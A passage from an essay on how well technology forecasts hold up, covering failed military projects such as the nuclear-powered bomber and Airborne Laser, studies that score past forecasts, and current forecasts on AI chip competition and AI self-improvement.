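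The four questions would have supported the railgun's sceptics. The rails were only one component, but the gun could not do its task without them, and no consumer industry was making better ones. Missiles were a substitute, but they replaced the whole gun because they could reach further. Small drones stayed in use because substitutes replaced only their weak parts.

Some other well-funded projects also failed. The United States worked for about 15 years on a nuclear-powered bomber and spent around $1 billion, but the shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor was too heavy, and President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. The Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 meant to shoot down ballistic missiles, had too short a range. In 2009 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, said it would need a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful.

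Some researchers have scored whole lists of old forecasts, which avoids picking only the memorable ones. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications did. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, studied 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. They found the forecasts highly accurate overall, and much more accurate for technologies that gather or process information than for those that produce physical effects.

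Both studies give some support to optimism about algorithms and to caution about factories and power plants. But they score predictions that something would happen. A study of predictions that something would not happen would be more useful here but harder to do, because people rarely list those predictions with dates. People who don't habitually underrate technology can also be cautious. Naam, who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI will take off by improving itself.

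Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome avoids the selection problem, and several current ones are specific enough to check. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output to be 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail by three to four years through 2030. Erdil's probability of 10 to 20% covers the period to late 2029. A single probability is hard to score, because an event with a 15% chance still happens about one time in seven.
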